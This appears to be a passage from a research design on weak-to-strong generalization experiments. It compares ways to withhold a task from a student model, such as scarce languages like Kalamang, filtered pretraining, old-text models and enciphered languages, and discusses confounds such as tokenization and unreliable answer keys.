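| What the copy has read | Student and ceiling, if demonstrations matter | PGR | Student and ceiling, if only knowledge matters | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 62%, 80% | 0.10 | 62%, 80% | 0.10 |
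| Text without demonstrations | 63%, 84% | 0.13 | 78%, 84% | 0.75 |
| Text with demonstrations | 79%, 85% | 0.76 | 79%, 85% | 0.76 |

The middle row distinguishes between the two explanations. If reading the language is enough to raise the student to 78%, the original student failed because it knew too little. If the student improves only after reading demonstrations, leakage probably accounts for much of the high PGRs on familiar tasks. The third copy is deliberately given leakage, and it also confirms that the weak labels are good enough.

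Burns and colleagues provide a precedent in their reward modelling task, where first training the student on the unlabeled conversations raised PGR by about 10–20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the best point, which required correct labels to identify, PGR reached about 30–40%.

The new design should avoid two weaknesses of the precedent. The first is the leakage that Burns and colleagues admit, since people or stronger models had written some of the answers. They suggest collecting answers only from weaker models. In the translation task, ordinary Kalamang text doesn't reveal which English translation is right. A grammar book might, because such books always contain translated examples, as *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) points out. The experimenter has to remove those examples from the second copy's reading.

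The second weakness is that unlabeled text can make existing knowledge easier to elicit as well as add new knowledge. Burns and colleagues tried the method because earlier work had found that training on unlabeled online reviews made sentiment salient inside a model. So if the second copy's student improves, the cause could be salience. If the text raises both the student and the ceiling, the model has probably learned something new, but if it raises only the student, the text has more likely made existing knowledge more salient.

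The text may also fail to teach the language at all, in which case the second copy's ceiling won't rise and the experiment won't test anything. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out of pretraining, and the models regained little of the missing knowledge. Giagnorio and colleagues had much better results with 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit, perhaps because a programming language has few rules and resembles others.

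Kalamang is a poor language for this step because it has almost no untranslated text. A better choice would be a language with plenty of untranslated text but few translations. The Norwegian that Samuel and colleagues used wouldn't work either, because the web has a lot of translated Norwegian.

### Withholding the task on purpose

An experimenter who doesn't want to rely on natural scarcity can filter the pretraining data, use a model trained only on old text, or invent a language.

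#### Filtered pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version removed all of them, while another used a small classifier to keep some harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

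The filtered models scored at chance when they had to rate each answer separately, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They have released the models, including an unfiltered version, so another researcher could fine-tune a filtered model and the unfiltered one on the same weak labels without repeating the expensive pretraining. The main drawback is that the unfiltered model isn't very strong. Its developers trained it only until it scored 50% on the biology test, where picking the longest answer scores 46%, so its latent advantage over the filtered models may be small.

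In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model had 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered data could predict medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the computation. To match a model filtered by document, it would need about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost only a little ability in biology.

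The relative effect of both methods grew with model size, which is useful for weak-to-strong research. The relative effect of natural scarcity tends to shrink with model size, because a large student learns more than its supervisor from whatever text remains.

Rathi and Radford also found that filtered models could learn to tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. They suggest the models were separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A student could use the same shortcut if the right answers contained more unfamiliar words than the wrong ones, so both right and wrong answers should come from the withheld domain.

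Filtering out a whole subject removes knowledge along with demonstrations, just as scarcity does. A more useful filter for this question would remove only the demonstrations. Shao and colleagues came close when they removed documents that mixed languages, which hurt translation far more than comprehension. Nobody has yet used such a model as a weak-to-strong student, although at 1.35 billion parameters it would take little compute to train.

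#### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers train models on text from before a given date. The largest such model discussed here is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

A date cutoff is simple but hard to enforce. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, probably from misdated documents or later footnotes. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces one of its model's leaks to journals that the library had dated by their first volume. Volumes from decades later got past the filter, and the model could answer a question about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

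Luo and colleagues found few such leaks. They tested several of these models on events after the models' cutoff dates, and none got more than 0.1% right by a strict standard or 0.9% by a lenient one. But this test could miss leaks, because a model that recalls little would score low even if its corpus contained those events. Their own model, with 7.24 billion parameters, got at most 6.2% right by the strict standard on events before its cutoff.

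Old text is also hard to learn from because scanning and transcribing it introduces errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 only halved the difference. With sample Python programs in the prompt, these models could write one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. That is impressive for a model that has never read about computers, but too limited for a useful programming experiment.

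Forecasting suits these models better. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models, each only on text available by a given date, and used them to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes another such series. A weak-to-strong experiment could have such models predict which of two events happened in the year after their training cutoff. Nobody had written down the answer by the cutoff, but the experimenter can look it up now. This makes forecasting closer to a superhuman problem than any Kalamang task. However, many events are unpredictable, which would limit any model's accuracy.

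Models with different training cutoffs can also be used to vary exposure to a topic in steps while keeping nearly everything else the same. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of Polish from before 1918, lists a family of models called Ranke-4B with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. An experimenter could ask each model about a 1930s technology.

#### Invented languages

The well-known constructed languages have too much text to be good holdouts. Jeong and colleagues collected more than 40,000 translated sentences in Klingon and about 21 million in Esperanto. But a new language is easy to make. In *ConlangCrafter* (2025), a language model designs the sounds, word forms, grammar and vocabulary in turn, without help from a linguist. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* uses a simpler method, enciphering French or Latin.

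Enciphered French has the same sentences and grammar as French, which removes most of the difference in difficulty. The experimenter can use the cipher to generate any number of correct answers, and as much untranslated text as the second copy of the student needs. A strong student could also work out regularities that a weak supervisor misses. However, the experiment might measure codebreaking more than language ability, and a student that recognised French grammar would find the task much easier.

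If the scarce domain is a constructed language, its vocabulary needs to be new as well as its name. Jeong and colleagues found that models translated constructed languages better the more those languages appeared in the pretraining data, but only if the languages borrowed their words from natural ones. The correlation was 0.73 in one translation direction and 0.56 in the other. For languages with made-up words, scores hardly depended on exposure, but the study included only a few of these, so it doesn't prove that exposure to them is harmless.

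Their training experiments also give a reason to try several label counts. On languages with made-up words, a 9-billion-parameter model barely improved during the first 16,000 tokens of translations, then improved steeply. A label that only indicates which of two translations is right carries much less information than a translation, so even the ceiling model might still barely improve with 1,000 labels.

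The table compares the options. The ratings of realism are judgements.

| Holdout | Cost | Completeness | Realism of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally scarce language | Fine-tuning, plus people who can check answers | Partial, and hard to verify | High |
| Filtered pretraining | Pretraining from scratch, or only fine-tuning with released models | Near-chance scores on the withheld subject | High |
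| Text before a date | Scanning, cleaning and pretraining, or only fine-tuning with released models | Few known leaks | High for forecasting, low for most modern work |
| Invented language | Fine-tuning and a little programming | Complete for words, but grammar and translation skills transfer | Low |

An enciphered language is the sensible place to start because it is easy to make and allows the most control. If experiments with it showed that demonstrations matter, researchers could use a natural language or a filtered model to test whether the effect holds on a realistic task.

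### Other reasons for a low score

Scarce domains have problems of their own that can look like an effect of missing exposure.

#### Tokenization

A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces that a model processes, and developers build it from strings that are frequent in a large corpus. A common French word is often a single token, while *sorat* might become three fragments, which the model has to combine before it can interpret the word. To estimate how much this hurts performance, the experimenter can repeat the French test with every word split into single letters and measure how far the score falls.

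Tokenization also distorts scores based on probability, because a sentence cut into more pieces has more chances to look unlikely. Luo and colleagues instead measured bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{text})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

Length in bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so using it allows a fair comparison between two models on the same text. It works less well for comparing languages, because a character takes three bytes in the Nepali script and usually one in French.

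#### Unreliable answers

The reference answers in a scarce language may be wrong. Jeong and colleagues used a language model to translate some of their reference sentences into English, so any translation errors became part of the answer key. In the design above, a changed detail might also be acceptable, for example if one Kalamang word covered both meanings. A speaker of the language should check at least a sample of the items.

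The Kalamang sentences come from speakers, while the French, Nepali and Guarani ones are translations from English. Even professional translators produce slightly unnatural text, as Samuel and colleagues note. If translated sentences stay closer to English, a model may match them with the right answer more easily, which would exaggerate the effect of scarcity. Testing a small set of sentences by native French writers would show whether this matters.

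#### Small tests

Jeong and colleagues set aside 10% of each language's sentences for testing, which leaves about eight for one language with 79 sentences. The 1,000 items proposed here are much better, but by the earlier standard-error calculation, differences of less than about 4 points still can't be detected reliably. Writing five wrong translations for each sentence would help less than it seems, because the model would be reading the same sentence each time. Testing several languages with similar exposure is better, and it also makes the result depend less on the peculiarities of any one language.

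#### Differences in difficulty

Changing the style of questions can shift scores even when the content stays similar. Luo and colleagues took common-sense questions about timeless activities such as cooking and had a language model rewrite them in a pre-1800 style. The accuracy of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%, while that of their own 1913 model rose from 36% to 40%. The rewriting was supposed to keep the difficulty the same, but we can't tell from the scores whether it did.

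Some languages are also harder to interpret for reasons unrelated to exposure. Toki Pona is a constructed language with only about 130 words, so a single sentence can have many meanings. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 averaged 52.1 on a 100-point scale when translating into it but only 34.5 when translating out of it, the reverse of the usual pattern. Fluent speakers of each language should therefore take the test in that language. If they can't tell two translations apart because the language doesn't express the difference, the item has no right answer and should be removed.
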